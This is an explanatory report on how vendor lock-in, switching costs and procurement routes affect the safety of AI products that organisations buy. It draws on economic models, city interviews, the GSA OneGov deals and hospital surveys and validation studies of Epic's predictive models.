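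The model has one vendor and no passage of time, and Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration, so the drop from 0.37 to 0.27 does not predict what a portability rule would achieve. Because it leaves out time, the model also cannot show a vendor working hard on safety to win customers and cutting back once it has them, or protecting a reputation it built over years.

The vendor in this model also never loses a sale because its product is unsafe. The deployer can see the level of mitigation but buys whenever auditability reaches the floor, and the vendor's costs don't include any compensation the deployer recovers. The vendor's only reason to mitigate is the regulator's penalty. If that penalty is zero, so is mitigation, even when switching is free. The model therefore produces the effort effect only through evidence and enforcement, and it cannot show buyers choosing a weaker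 vendor over a stronger one.

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, modelled vendors that do compete for customers. Several makers of a free product, such as a web browser, each choose a level of security. A share L of all users is loyal and never moves, and the rest divide themselves among the vendors in proportion to how secure each product is. When n vendors differ only in their number of loyal users, each chooses the security level

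x = √[(1 − L)·(n − 1)/n²·a/φ]

where a is the revenue per user and φ sets the cost of security. If half of all users are loyal, every vendor's security is 29% lower than if none were. If 90% are loyal, it is 68% lower. This is the effort effect without any regulator.

In Jo's model, security also depends on the number of vendors. A monopolist invests nothing in security because doing so wins it no new users. Security per vendor is highest with two vendors and falls as more enter, because each then has a smaller share of the market to gain. It is 20% lower with five vendors than with two. The model therefore implies that security suffers when customers cannot or will not leave, but not necessarily when vendors have few competitors.

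### When buyers cannot see how safe a product is

Jo assumes that users who are free to switch products can tell which one is more secure. If they can't tell, a vendor gains few customers by making its product more secure. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970 through the example of used cars, in an argument now known as the market for lemons.

Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the "market for lemons", an economic model of used-car sales, to security products. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000.

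In *A Security Market for Lemons*, Schneier describes Secustick, a USB memory stick whose maker said it erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Testers at the website Tweakers found that it neither erased nor encrypted the data. Schneier, a security specialist, admitted he could not tell whether a rival's encrypted stick was any better. He also recalled that more than a hundred firewall products competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that the successful ones were easy to install and use but were not the most secure.

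Suppose a rival's AI assistant blocks 90 of 100 malicious documents and the incumbent's blocks 70. The better protection costs the rival $3 per employee each month, and the county would gladly pay $8 for it. But both vendors' brochures promise "advanced protection", and the county has no way to check. It won't pay $3 more for a promise any vendor could make, so the rival has to absorb the cost, give up the customer or weaken the protection. Unlike a used car's owner, a software vendor can change the quality of what it sells, so when buyers can't judge quality, vendors can end up putting less effort into it, and good products can be driven out of the market.

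A county that cannot compare safety will compare price, features and how well the assistant works with its email, and its present vendor usually does well on email. The lemons argument therefore explains why a safer rival may fail to win the contract, but it does not by itself favour incumbents or show that the rival is usually safer.

A correspondent quoted by Leichter (2007) in *interesting paper on the economics of security* raised a good objection to the comparison with cars by pointing out that every used car is different. Thousands of customers buy the same security product, so a single good test could inform them all. Schneier answers that complex products are hard to test well, and that the vendor has usually released a new version by the time the testers finish. Reviewers then fall back on what they can easily measure, such as a firewall's speed. AI assistants are even harder to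 test, because their behaviour also depends on each customer's documents and permissions.

Ian Grigg points out in *The Market for Silver Bullets* that the seller may not know how good the product is either. This seems at least partly true of AI, since developers keep discovering attacks that their own testing missed. If the vendor knows as little as the buyer, forcing it to disclose what it knows will not help much, and somebody has to run new tests.

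A warranty could help buyers, because promising to pay for leaks costs a careless vendor more than a careful one. The consumer terms that Pandit and colleagues examined instead disclaim any assurance of quality. Buyers also rely on reputation, but Anderson argued that managers who fear blame often buy big-name products they know to be inferior.

### Why a large incumbent might be safer

Some of the most effective safety work costs about the same however many customers a vendor has. Suppose a vendor spends $10 million a year on a team that attacks its own product to find weaknesses. That is $1 per user for a vendor with 10 million users and $100 per user for a rival with 100,000. The larger vendor can afford specialists that the smaller one cannot, and all its customers get the fixes for the weaknesses those specialists find.

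Large vendors also see more attacks. If a new kind of malicious document reaches one user in a million each day, a vendor with 10 million users receives about ten on the first day. The rival with 100,000 users waits ten days on average for its first. By then the large vendor may already have a filter that blocks it. (Attackers also prefer large targets, so some of this advantage goes on defending against attacks that a small vendor would never face.)

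The argument from reputation is that a large vendor has more to lose, since a leak in its AI assistant can damage sales of its email, servers and other products. *Competition, product safety, and product liability* (Chen and Hua, 2015) formally models part of this argument. When rival products become more alike, prices fall, and so does the profit that a firm protects by keeping a good safety record. A firm with some market power can therefore have a stronger reason to be careful. Adding competitors has a mixed effect in the model, because it reduces both the value of a good reputation and the money a firm could save by cutting safety.

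Locked-in customers are less likely to leave after a safety failure, but each one can be more profitable, so lock-in can either weaken or strengthen a vendor's incentive to protect its reputation. The vendor's average loss per customer is roughly its profit per customer multiplied by the share who leave. Suppose a vendor in a competitive market earns $20 per customer and would lose 40% of them after a serious leak, for an average loss of $8. A vendor with locked-in customers earns $100 from each but would lose only 5% of them, so its average loss is $5 and it has less reason to be careful. If 10% would leave, its average loss is $10 and it has more reason to be careful than the competitive vendor. Large vendors also need new customers, who are not yet locked in and may have heard about the leak.

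Anderson argued that in markets where the leader tends to win everything, it is rational for a vendor to ship an insecure product now and fix it later, when customers are locked in. *Sell First Fix Later* reaches a related result in a formal model. Because a patch costs about the same to write for a thousand customers as for a million, a larger market gives the vendor more reason to release a product early, with more bugs, and fix it afterwards. Fixing a bug after release may be tolerable if it only causes crashes, but a patch cannot recover salary data that an assistant has already leaked.

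### What software patches and car inspections suggest

Nobody has tested Burnat and Davidson's model on AI vendors. The nearest evidence concerns how quickly software companies repair security flaws.

In *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) found that competition from similar products led vendors to release patches 52 days earlier on average. They also found that a 10% increase in a product's sales was associated with patches arriving about 2.5 days earlier, which supports the argument from scale. In the journal version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), they found that vendors also patched faster when companies outside their own market shared the flaw.

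Jo's data, however, link less competition to faster patching. For 586 browser flaws from 2007 to 2016, vendors took about 100 days on average to release a patch, and about five days less for each competitor fewer. This benefit seemed to shrink when the vendor had over 40% or 50% of the market, but the change was statistically significant under only one of Jo's two estimation methods. Three-quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the result may depend heavily on one company. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) again found both effects with data from 2009 to 2018.

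These studies partly support both sides, but they measure how quickly companies repair flaws, and a company can repair flaws quickly because it shipped so many. They also measure competition or market share rather than switching costs, which are low for browsers because people can install a second one in minutes.

All of this assumes that customers want more safety, and sometimes they don't. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass even if the cars pollute. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. When they faced competition, new garages were more lenient than established ones. Garages whose customers were less likely to leave were less likely to become lenient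 as competition increased.

AI controls can annoy customers in the same way. Staff get irritated when a filter blocks harmless requests or an assistant asks for approval before every email. The residents whom a leak would harm have no part in choosing the software. If the county could switch vendors in a day, it might switch to the one that interrupts staff less. Easier switching gives vendors a reason to supply what buyers want, which improves safety only if buyers want safety and can recognise it.

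### How to tell the two sides apart

The best way to test whether lock-in reduces effort on safeguards is to look for a change in how hard it is to switch vendors while the vendor's size stays about the same. Comparing large vendors with small ones would not separate the effects of lock-in and size, because large vendors usually have both more resources and more locked-in customers. Burnat and Davidson suggest studying migrations between providers and rules that force products to work together. If lock-in does reduce effort, deployers should monitor more once leaving becomes easier, and the vendor's controls should do better in independent tests, even if its documents hardly change. If scale and reputation matter more, the test results should stay flat or get worse as the vendor's profits shrink.

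Researchers could also compare products from the same company. Suppose a company sells an AI model through an API, which customers can leave within weeks, and also inside an office suite that would take them years to replace. The company's size and reputation are the same in both cases. If the company consistently took longer to fix equally difficult flaws in the office suite, that would be good evidence that lock-in reduces effort.

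The selection effect needs a different test because it concerns which product the buyer picks. The test would involve running the same attacks against incumbents and their realistic rivals, publishing the scores, and watching what buyers did next. If the incumbents scored as well as the rivals, there would be no selection effect to explain. If they scored worse and buyers moved to the safer products, the obstacle would have been poor information, as in the market for lemons. If buyers still stayed with a weaker incumbent, switching costs or habit would be the more likely cause.

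## How does AI enter an organisation without a safety review?

In many organisations, a safety review starts when somebody asks to buy a product. The IT and legal departments then examine it before the organisation pays. AI that arrives without a purchase, or through a very small one, can enter without this review.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities about how their cities acquire AI. The interviews ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. Most of the employees worked in IT or innovation departments, and five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves. The researchers found the employees through personal contacts, and ten of the 19 worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents, so the results may not hold for small towns.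 The researchers interviewed no vendors.

### The full bidding route

A city that follows the full procurement process publishes a request for proposals describing what it needs, and vendors reply in detail. In one city, ten employees gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan, then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. Once a city has chosen a vendor, the two agree a contract, which in some cities the council must approve.

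The procurement process gives lawyers, purchasing staff and IT staff a chance to object, but cities designed it for ordinary goods and software. IT reviewers usually checked a product's security, ease of use and setup, and compatibility with the city's existing technology. The compatibility check favours the incumbent vendor, as it did when federal agencies bought mainframes. Reviewers did not usually check whether the software worked as claimed, since people tend to assume that ordinary software does. One team bought an AI chatbot and never discussed the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

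When a vendor kept a product behind a paywall, cities also had to sign a contract before they could evaluate it locally. Three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract, but only after the system had caused harm.

### The routes around it

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without competitive bidding. They base this on interviews and did not count purchases, but it is plausible because many AI tools cost too little to trigger a city's bidding rules.

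| Route | Who decides | What happens to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Full bidding | A committee, with legal, purchasing and IT staff | The city can negotiate its own terms |
| Small purchase, free service or donation | Often one employee or department | The city accepts the vendor's standard terms |
| Another government's contract | Often the department that wants the product, without the purchasing office | The city usually takes over the other government's terms |
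| AI added to software already in use | The vendor | The old contract continues |

A procurement director said that price thresholds let a city concentrate on its riskiest purchases, using price to measure risk. But price is a poor measure of AI risk, because a free tool can still read residents' tax records. In one city, an employee used a free transcription service that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. Palantir, a data-analysis company, donated predictive policing software to New Orleans.

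Where departments can buy their own tools, the IT office may learn about a tool only after staff have started using it. An IT director in one large city said purchases below a five-figure sum got little oversight. Another large city centrally reviews everything that involves a vendor, including gifts, so a city can close this gap.

### Reviews, and the power to say no

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a ticket. Trained IT staff then assess the risks and may ask the vendor for changes. A city can require this review even for free tools. Cities had also begun to use questions and contract terms from the GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments, but these help only when a city runs a bidding round or negotiates a contract.

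Some reviewers could stop a purchase, while others could only advise. In one city, where policy made the AI review a condition of buying, a reviewer turned down a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Where reviewers could only advise, many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

Employees described some helpful vendors. One disclosed the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city changed its policy to keep them out of places where they were inaccurate. But the researchers heard many more stories of vendors that withheld basic information or refused to amend their terms. Three employees could not get accuracy figures by demographic group, and three could not keep their city's data out of AI training. Johnson and colleagues do not distinguish large vendors from small ones, or incumbents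 from newcomers, so lock-in may not explain all of these refusals.

### When the AI arrives as an update

Software updates favour incumbents more than any other route. Suppose the county with 5,000 office staff renews its office software for three years, and in the second year the vendor releases an update that adds an AI assistant to the email program. Nobody has asked to buy anything, so nobody fills in a form or opens a ticket. Even a city that checks every order in its purchasing system for AI would miss this one. A rival that wants to sell the county an assistant still has to get through the whole purchasing process, while the incumbent's assistant is already on every desk. (Hospitals often get AI inside their health-record software in a similar way.)

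Updates can therefore cause both the selection effect and the default effect. Sometimes an administrator can't change the vendor's settings. Two employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had refused to let their cities opt out of new AI features. Six described struggling to disable AI features that vendors had built deep into software their cities needed.

If the vendor provides the settings, an administrator can turn the AI assistant off or limit it to a few staff while somebody tests it. Otherwise, the organisation must accept the assistant or give up the whole product. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the service's AI notetaker. A city can replace a video-call service fairly easily, but a vendor is unlikely to believe that it would move 5,000 people's email, files and logins to get rid of an assistant.

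Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, reached US federal agencies by a similar route, except that each agency had to agree to it. In September 2025, Microsoft's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025) offered Copilot free for up to 12 months to users who already had the company's G5 licence, an office package with extra security features. The General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) gave agencies until September 2026 to opt in. Agencies that opted in get 50% off Copilot in the second year and 25% off in the third, according to the reseller Carahsoft's *Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Cloud Services, and Dynamics 365 Procurement*.

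An agency could decline the offer, stop after the free year, or continue at a rising price. The reseller suggests spending the second year building reusable Copilot agents, which could make it harder to stop using Copilot.

The same agreement also made some safety controls cheaper. According to GSA's *OneGov IT*, it took 75% off a tool for managing user access and 50% off security monitoring. Microsoft waived its fees for moving data out of its cloud, which makes it less expensive to switch providers.

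### Nearly free assistants for federal agencies

The Copilot offer was part of OneGov, a GSA programme in which the federal government negotiates prices as a single customer. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 each, and similar offers from other AI companies followed. The current prices below come from GSA's *Buy SI*, which GSA updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new name for AI.)

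| Assistant | First price | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per user | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Unchanged until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | Unchanged until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Unchanged until March 2027 |

FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, making AI available to about 3.4 million people. GSA still tells agencies to follow the usual ordering rules and to start with a small group of users. Cloud providers must have a federal security authorisation called FedRAMP or be in the process of getting one, so an agency may be able to start using a product before the security review is complete.

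Ask Sage, a rival vendor, protested against the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini deals. It alleged that they did not meet federal security requirements, got around competition rules and could lock agencies in, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025). GSA had added Claude to an existing contract held by Carahsoft, which also held the contract for ChatGPT. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears such protests, dismissed the one against Claude in December 2025 because it does not review how agencies administer contracts, as its decision *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains. GAO therefore did not rule on the security or lock-in allegations, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). Ask Sage had a commercial reason to object, so its allegations may have been wrong.

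### What happened when the cheap year ended

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, warned before the offers expired that agencies would lose their bargaining power at renewal. According to FedScoop, she argued that staff grow attached to a tool that holds their projects, even when nothing technical stops them from switching.

The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI agreed a 27-month deal, starting the next day, that halves the price of tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies measure use. GSA says the deal has no minimum order and no access fee. Anthropic extended its $1 offer to the end of October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). It then moved to a 40% discount on tokens, also with no minimum (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement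 with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its 47-cent price twice.

With no minimum, agencies can cut their use or leave without penalty. But their bills can still rise. If a department's 10,000 staff each use $20 of ChatGPT a month at list price, the department now pays $1.2 million a year instead of $1. A percentage discount protects a buyer only if the vendor does not raise the list price. Under token pricing, some safety controls also add to the bill, because an agency that has a second model check the assistant's answers pays for both models.

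It is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from lock-in. Nobody could have expected a $1 price to last, and Wilkinson reports that private companies have also been moving quickly from per-user to usage-based pricing.

OneGov also helped new vendors compete with established ones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supplied the government's office software, and the discounts brought their products to staff who might otherwise have used only the assistant built into their email. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use of Claude in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. For a while, an agency could have run the same safety tests on ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity for $2.14 in licence fees. A large discount can therefore make it easier to compare products, if the agency does so before the discount ends.

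### What a buyer can repair afterwards

An organisation that finds a problem in AI it has already bought may try to correct the output. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested this on software that predicts which college students will not complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact them early. A public college in Ontario had bought a system that chose the predictive model automatically, and the college's staff could not change the model.

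The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica using 168,550 of the college's student records. They used half the records for training, a quarter for adjustments and the remaining 42,138 for the final test. They then treated the replica as sealed and applied six published methods for making predictions fairer between groups.

Five of the methods used only each student's score, s, and demographic group, g, once the researchers had set them up. Such a method amounts to a rule

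d = f(s, g)

where d is the decision to flag the student or not. The college can move the cut-off score, or set a different one for each group. It can't separate a struggling student from a successful one if both have the same score and belong to the same group, because that would take information the score does not contain.

The table below gives the share of students who did not complete their programmes and whom the system failed to flag, for three of the six methods.

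| Method | Group | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification with bias scores | Women | 56.1% | 83.7% |
| Modification with bias scores | Men | 40.6% | 73.4% |
| Bias mitigation | International students | 56.3% | 77.3% |
| Bias mitigation | Domestic students | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Group-balanced prediction | International students | 56.3% | 8.7% |
| Group-balanced prediction | Domestic students | 43.8% | 16.4% |

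Modification with bias scores worked as intended. The model had recognised successful women more often than successful men, and after the correction it recognised over 99% of both. But it did this by predicting success for nearly everybody, so it missed far more struggling students than before. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", because the figures on the college's dashboard look fairer while students are no better off, or worse off.

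Group-balanced prediction missed far fewer struggling students, but only because it flagged about half of all new students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. A college with many more advisers might manage that, so staffing is as much an obstacle here as the vendor.

One bias mitigation method widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students because the researchers' version treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, against 75.6% of domestic students. All 706 changes went to international students. Another method, reject option, had the same flaw. When the researchers set it to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, the gap shrank from 16.1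 to 8.6 percentage points, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%.

The study does not measure how much harm the vendor's control caused, because it has no comparison in which the college could retrain the model. A college with full access could have made the same mistake about group size. When groups succeed at different rates, it is also mathematically impossible to satisfy every common definition of fairness at once, whoever owns the model. The percentages come from a replica at one college and will differ elsewhere, but the limit on rules of the form f(s, g) applies to any buyer that receives only a score.

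A county with an AI assistant has more options than the college, because it can block the assistant's access to a folder without changing the model. It can also add its own filter if the product allows one. But it cannot retrain the vendor's model to recognise malicious instructions better.

### Buyers who cannot vet anything themselves

A small town may have nobody who can judge an AI product. One procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues that she did not really know what the risks of AI were. A buyer like this may realistically have to choose between someone else's review and no review. If a thorough review costs $50,000, 200 towns would spend $10 million commissioning their own, but only $50,000 if one town commissioned it and the rest joined its contract. Together they could also afford a much better review.

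Some of the city employees wanted an outside body to vet AI systems for them, and OneGov offers part of this. The renewed ChatGPT and Claude deals are open to state, local and tribal governments, and the ChatGPT deal includes GSA's contract terms on AI. GSA also says that OneGov agreements set common expectations for support, security patches and access controls, which a small town could hardly negotiate alone.

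Slow reviews carry risks too. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. Staff waiting a year for an approved assistant may paste residents' records into a free one. Updates also deliver security fixes, so a county that sent every update to a committee would leave known flaws open for longer.

The protection a shared contract gives depends on what the first buyer examined. The cities in the study often added no terms when they joined another government's contract, so if that government had signed before it had any AI clauses, those cities have none either. A shared review also covers only the product, not each buyer's files and settings. A town that uses GSA's prices and terms still needs its own staff to check, for example, whether every employee can open the salary folder.

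## What do hospitals show about AI bought from the incumbent vendor?

American hospitals are the best-measured case of organisations getting AI from a vendor they already use. They keep patients' charts, test results and prescriptions in software called an electronic health record, and the company that makes this software often supplies AI models that run inside it. That company is about as hard to replace as a vendor can be, because switching means moving every chart and retraining most of the hospital's staff.

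The American Hospital Association sends a yearly IT survey to hospital chief executives nationwide, and more than 2,000 hospitals answer. They report which health record vendor they use, who developed their AI, and how much of it they have tested on their own patients. Researchers have also checked some vendors' models against what later happened to patients.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the largest record vendor, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them were using it.

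Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores the model had given 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, over 38,455 hospital stays. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is

AUC = P(s₁ > s₀)

where s₁ is the score of a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and s₀ is the score of a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. Epic's documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63.

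Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. Doctors had already begun treating most of the 843. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's reply to the researchers. Epic said they had left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a team that wants to flag more possible cases. It also denied that the model was secret, saying customers' administrators could see the full formula and Epic's accuracy figures.

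The threshold does not explain the result. A higher one would have cut false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The argument about tuning is stronger because tuning might have improved the scores, but it also means that a hospital using the model as delivered had no good reason to rely on Epic's figures. Access to the formula helps a hospital only if someone there can test it.

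Epic and the Michigan team disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical signs and counted only the scores from before sepsis began. The lead researcher accepts in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and of little clinical use.

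The model's accuracy depended heavily on timing because it used signs such as antibiotic orders, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second study, of 77,000 adult patients, in which the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before any treatment or tests for sepsis. A vendor could therefore publish a good accuracy figure for a model that mostly repeated what doctors had already noticed.

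### The second version, and Epic's other models

Epic released a new version in 2022. According to a news report kept by the AI Incident Database, the new version used the current international definition of sepsis, which Epic said had not existed when it developed the first model. The new version no longer relied on antibiotic orders, and hospitals could retrain it on data from their own past patients.

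*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and updated versions of Epic's sepsis model at four large health systems, using 227,091 patient encounters. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. This time, the results were consistent with Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86.

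The new version still needs a lot of local work. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get many false alerts. Even with the right threshold, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. All four health systems had retrained the model first, so the study cannot show how well it works as delivered.

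Epic's other models have a mixed record. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of outside studies and compared them with Epic's figures.

| Epic model | What it predicts | Epic's AUC | AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | Intensive care or death | 0.80 | 0.79 |
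| Sepsis, first version | Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned Readmission | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Patient No-Show | A missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Two of the five come close to Epic's figures, and the other three fall well short. Results also varied widely between hospitals, with the first sepsis model's AUC ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one study. In *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic told TechTarget that the outside studies had mostly tested its first-generation models and that it advises customers to validate and adapt its tools locally. Patel and colleagues also point out that disappointing results outside the development sites are not unique to one vendor. The table therefore shows that a hospital should not rely on its vendor's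 accuracy figures, but not that another vendor's would be more reliable.

### Do hospitals test what their record vendor supplies?

MedTech Dive notes that regulators do not treat many of these tools as medical devices. Local testing therefore matters more, because the hospital's own test may be the only independent one.

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed the 2023 survey, and Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* summarises their results. Of the hospitals using predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for one racial group. Hospitals that built some of their own models were more likely to test. About a quarter of the hospitals used only their record vendor's models. Nong and her colleagues warned that hospitals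 that rely on these models and test less could be using inaccurate or biased ones without knowing it.

This is the best survey evidence that buying AI from the incumbent vendor is associated with weaker controls, but Nong and colleagues attribute the pattern mostly to hospitals' in-house skills rather than to the vendor. Building a model and testing one take similar skills, so hospitals with data scientists tend to do both. A hospital without data scientists would probably test no more if it bought from a new vendor. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists other possible reasons for skipping tests, including cost and a belief that nobody requires them.

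*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from ONC, the federal office for health IT, reports that 71% of hospitals in the 2024 survey used predictive AI in their records. Of these, 80% had models from their record vendor, 52% from a third party and 50% from their own staff. The table covers these hospitals, and its last two columns give the share that had tested most or all of their models.

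| Type of hospital | Uses record vendor's AI | Builds its own | Tests accuracy | Tests for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the leading record vendor | 90% | 56% | 80% | 64% |
| On any other record vendor | 59% | 38% | 52% | 45% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 79% | 55% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 82% | 23% | 41% | 31% |
| For-profit | 25% | 43% | 83% | 83% |
| Non-profit | 89% | 54% | 72% | 55% |
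| Government-owned | 86% | 35% | 53% | 43% |

Epic's customers used their record vendor's AI far more than other hospitals did, but they also tested more and were more likely to monitor models after installing them (63% versus 49%). We would expect the reverse if buying from the incumbent made hospitals careless.

Data scientists at these hospitals might explain some of the extra testing, since the hospitals also built more of their own AI in 2024, but something else must contribute. In 2023, other vendors' customers built more (59% to 50%), yet Epic's customers still tested accuracy more (69% to 53%). A large vendor may make testing easier by giving every customer the same documentation and tools, which would be an advantage of a large incumbent.

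For-profit hospitals fit the opposite view. Only a quarter of them used their record vendor's AI, and they tested more than any other group in the table.

In the survey, hospitals report what share of all their models they have tested, without separating the vendor's models from the rest. A hospital that tests the four models it built but not the one that came with its health record system can truthfully answer "most". The survey therefore cannot show whether hospitals trust their record vendor's models more than models from other sources.

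### Generative AI

Generative AI writes text, such as a draft reply to a patient. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the 2024 survey to see which hospitals had adopted it first. Among hospitals with predictive models, 47.7% of those using their record vendor's models already had generative AI in the record, compared with 12.1% of those without the vendor's models.

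Hospitals with and without their record vendor's predictive models differ mostly in when they adopt generative AI. Another 55.0% of those without the models planned to start within a year, against 22.0% of those with them. Counting both users and planners, the shares are nearly equal, at 67% and 70%. Everson and colleagues then compared hospitals of similar size, ownership, record vendor and testing habits. Among those using or planning to use generative AI, hospitals with the vendor's predictive models were still 22.4 percentage points more likely to be using it already.

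Adopting AI early would be a safety problem if hospitals had not yet learned to test it. Everson and colleagues counted how many of three practices (accuracy tests, bias tests and monitoring after installation) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models.

| Testing practices | Already using generative AI | Planning to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
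| One | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Two | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| All three | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

The most thorough hospitals were evenly split between using generative AI and planning to use it. After adjustment, they were 12.1 percentage points less likely than hospitals with one practice to be using it already. Everson and colleagues suggest that hospitals with a record of testing everything are more cautious and wait for better evidence.

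But more than half of the hospitals that tested least had no plans to add a language model to patients' records in the next year. The 28.2% of them that had already added one are worrying, because they did so without routinely testing the simpler models they already had. They make up about 9% of all hospitals with predictive models.

By 2025 the record vendors no longer dominated. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI. Of these, 85% had tools from a third party and 61% had tools from their record vendor. The most common tool was the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. A scribe needs less from the record than a sepsis model does, so an outside company can supply one more easily.

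Hospitals still mostly buy AI from their health record vendor when the tool has to work closely with the record. Among hospitals using AI to write messages to patients through the record's portal, 77% got it only from their record vendor. Among those offering chatbots that patients use directly, 83% got them only from other sources. Business software showed a similar split, with established vendors leading in HR and newcomers in coding.

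Epic's customers were 42 points more likely than similar hospitals to use their record vendor's generative AI, yet they were no less likely to use a third party's. If inertia were keeping rivals out, Epic's customers should have bought less from them. Instead, hospitals seem to add the vendor's tools to the others. (A third party need not be a newcomer, though. One of the survey's examples of generative AI is a scribe from Nuance, which belongs to Microsoft, and many hospitals were already Microsoft customers.)

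The concern may then be that hospitals use more AI than their staff can test. Hospitals with AI from their record vendor used AI for about 2.5 more of the survey's 16 purposes than similar hospitals without AI from that vendor. Richwine and colleagues did not examine whether testing kept pace with this greater use.

### Size, money and hospital chains

Hospitals in multi-hospital systems test far more than independent ones, and systems may be more likely to choose Epic. This might explain why Epic's customers test more.

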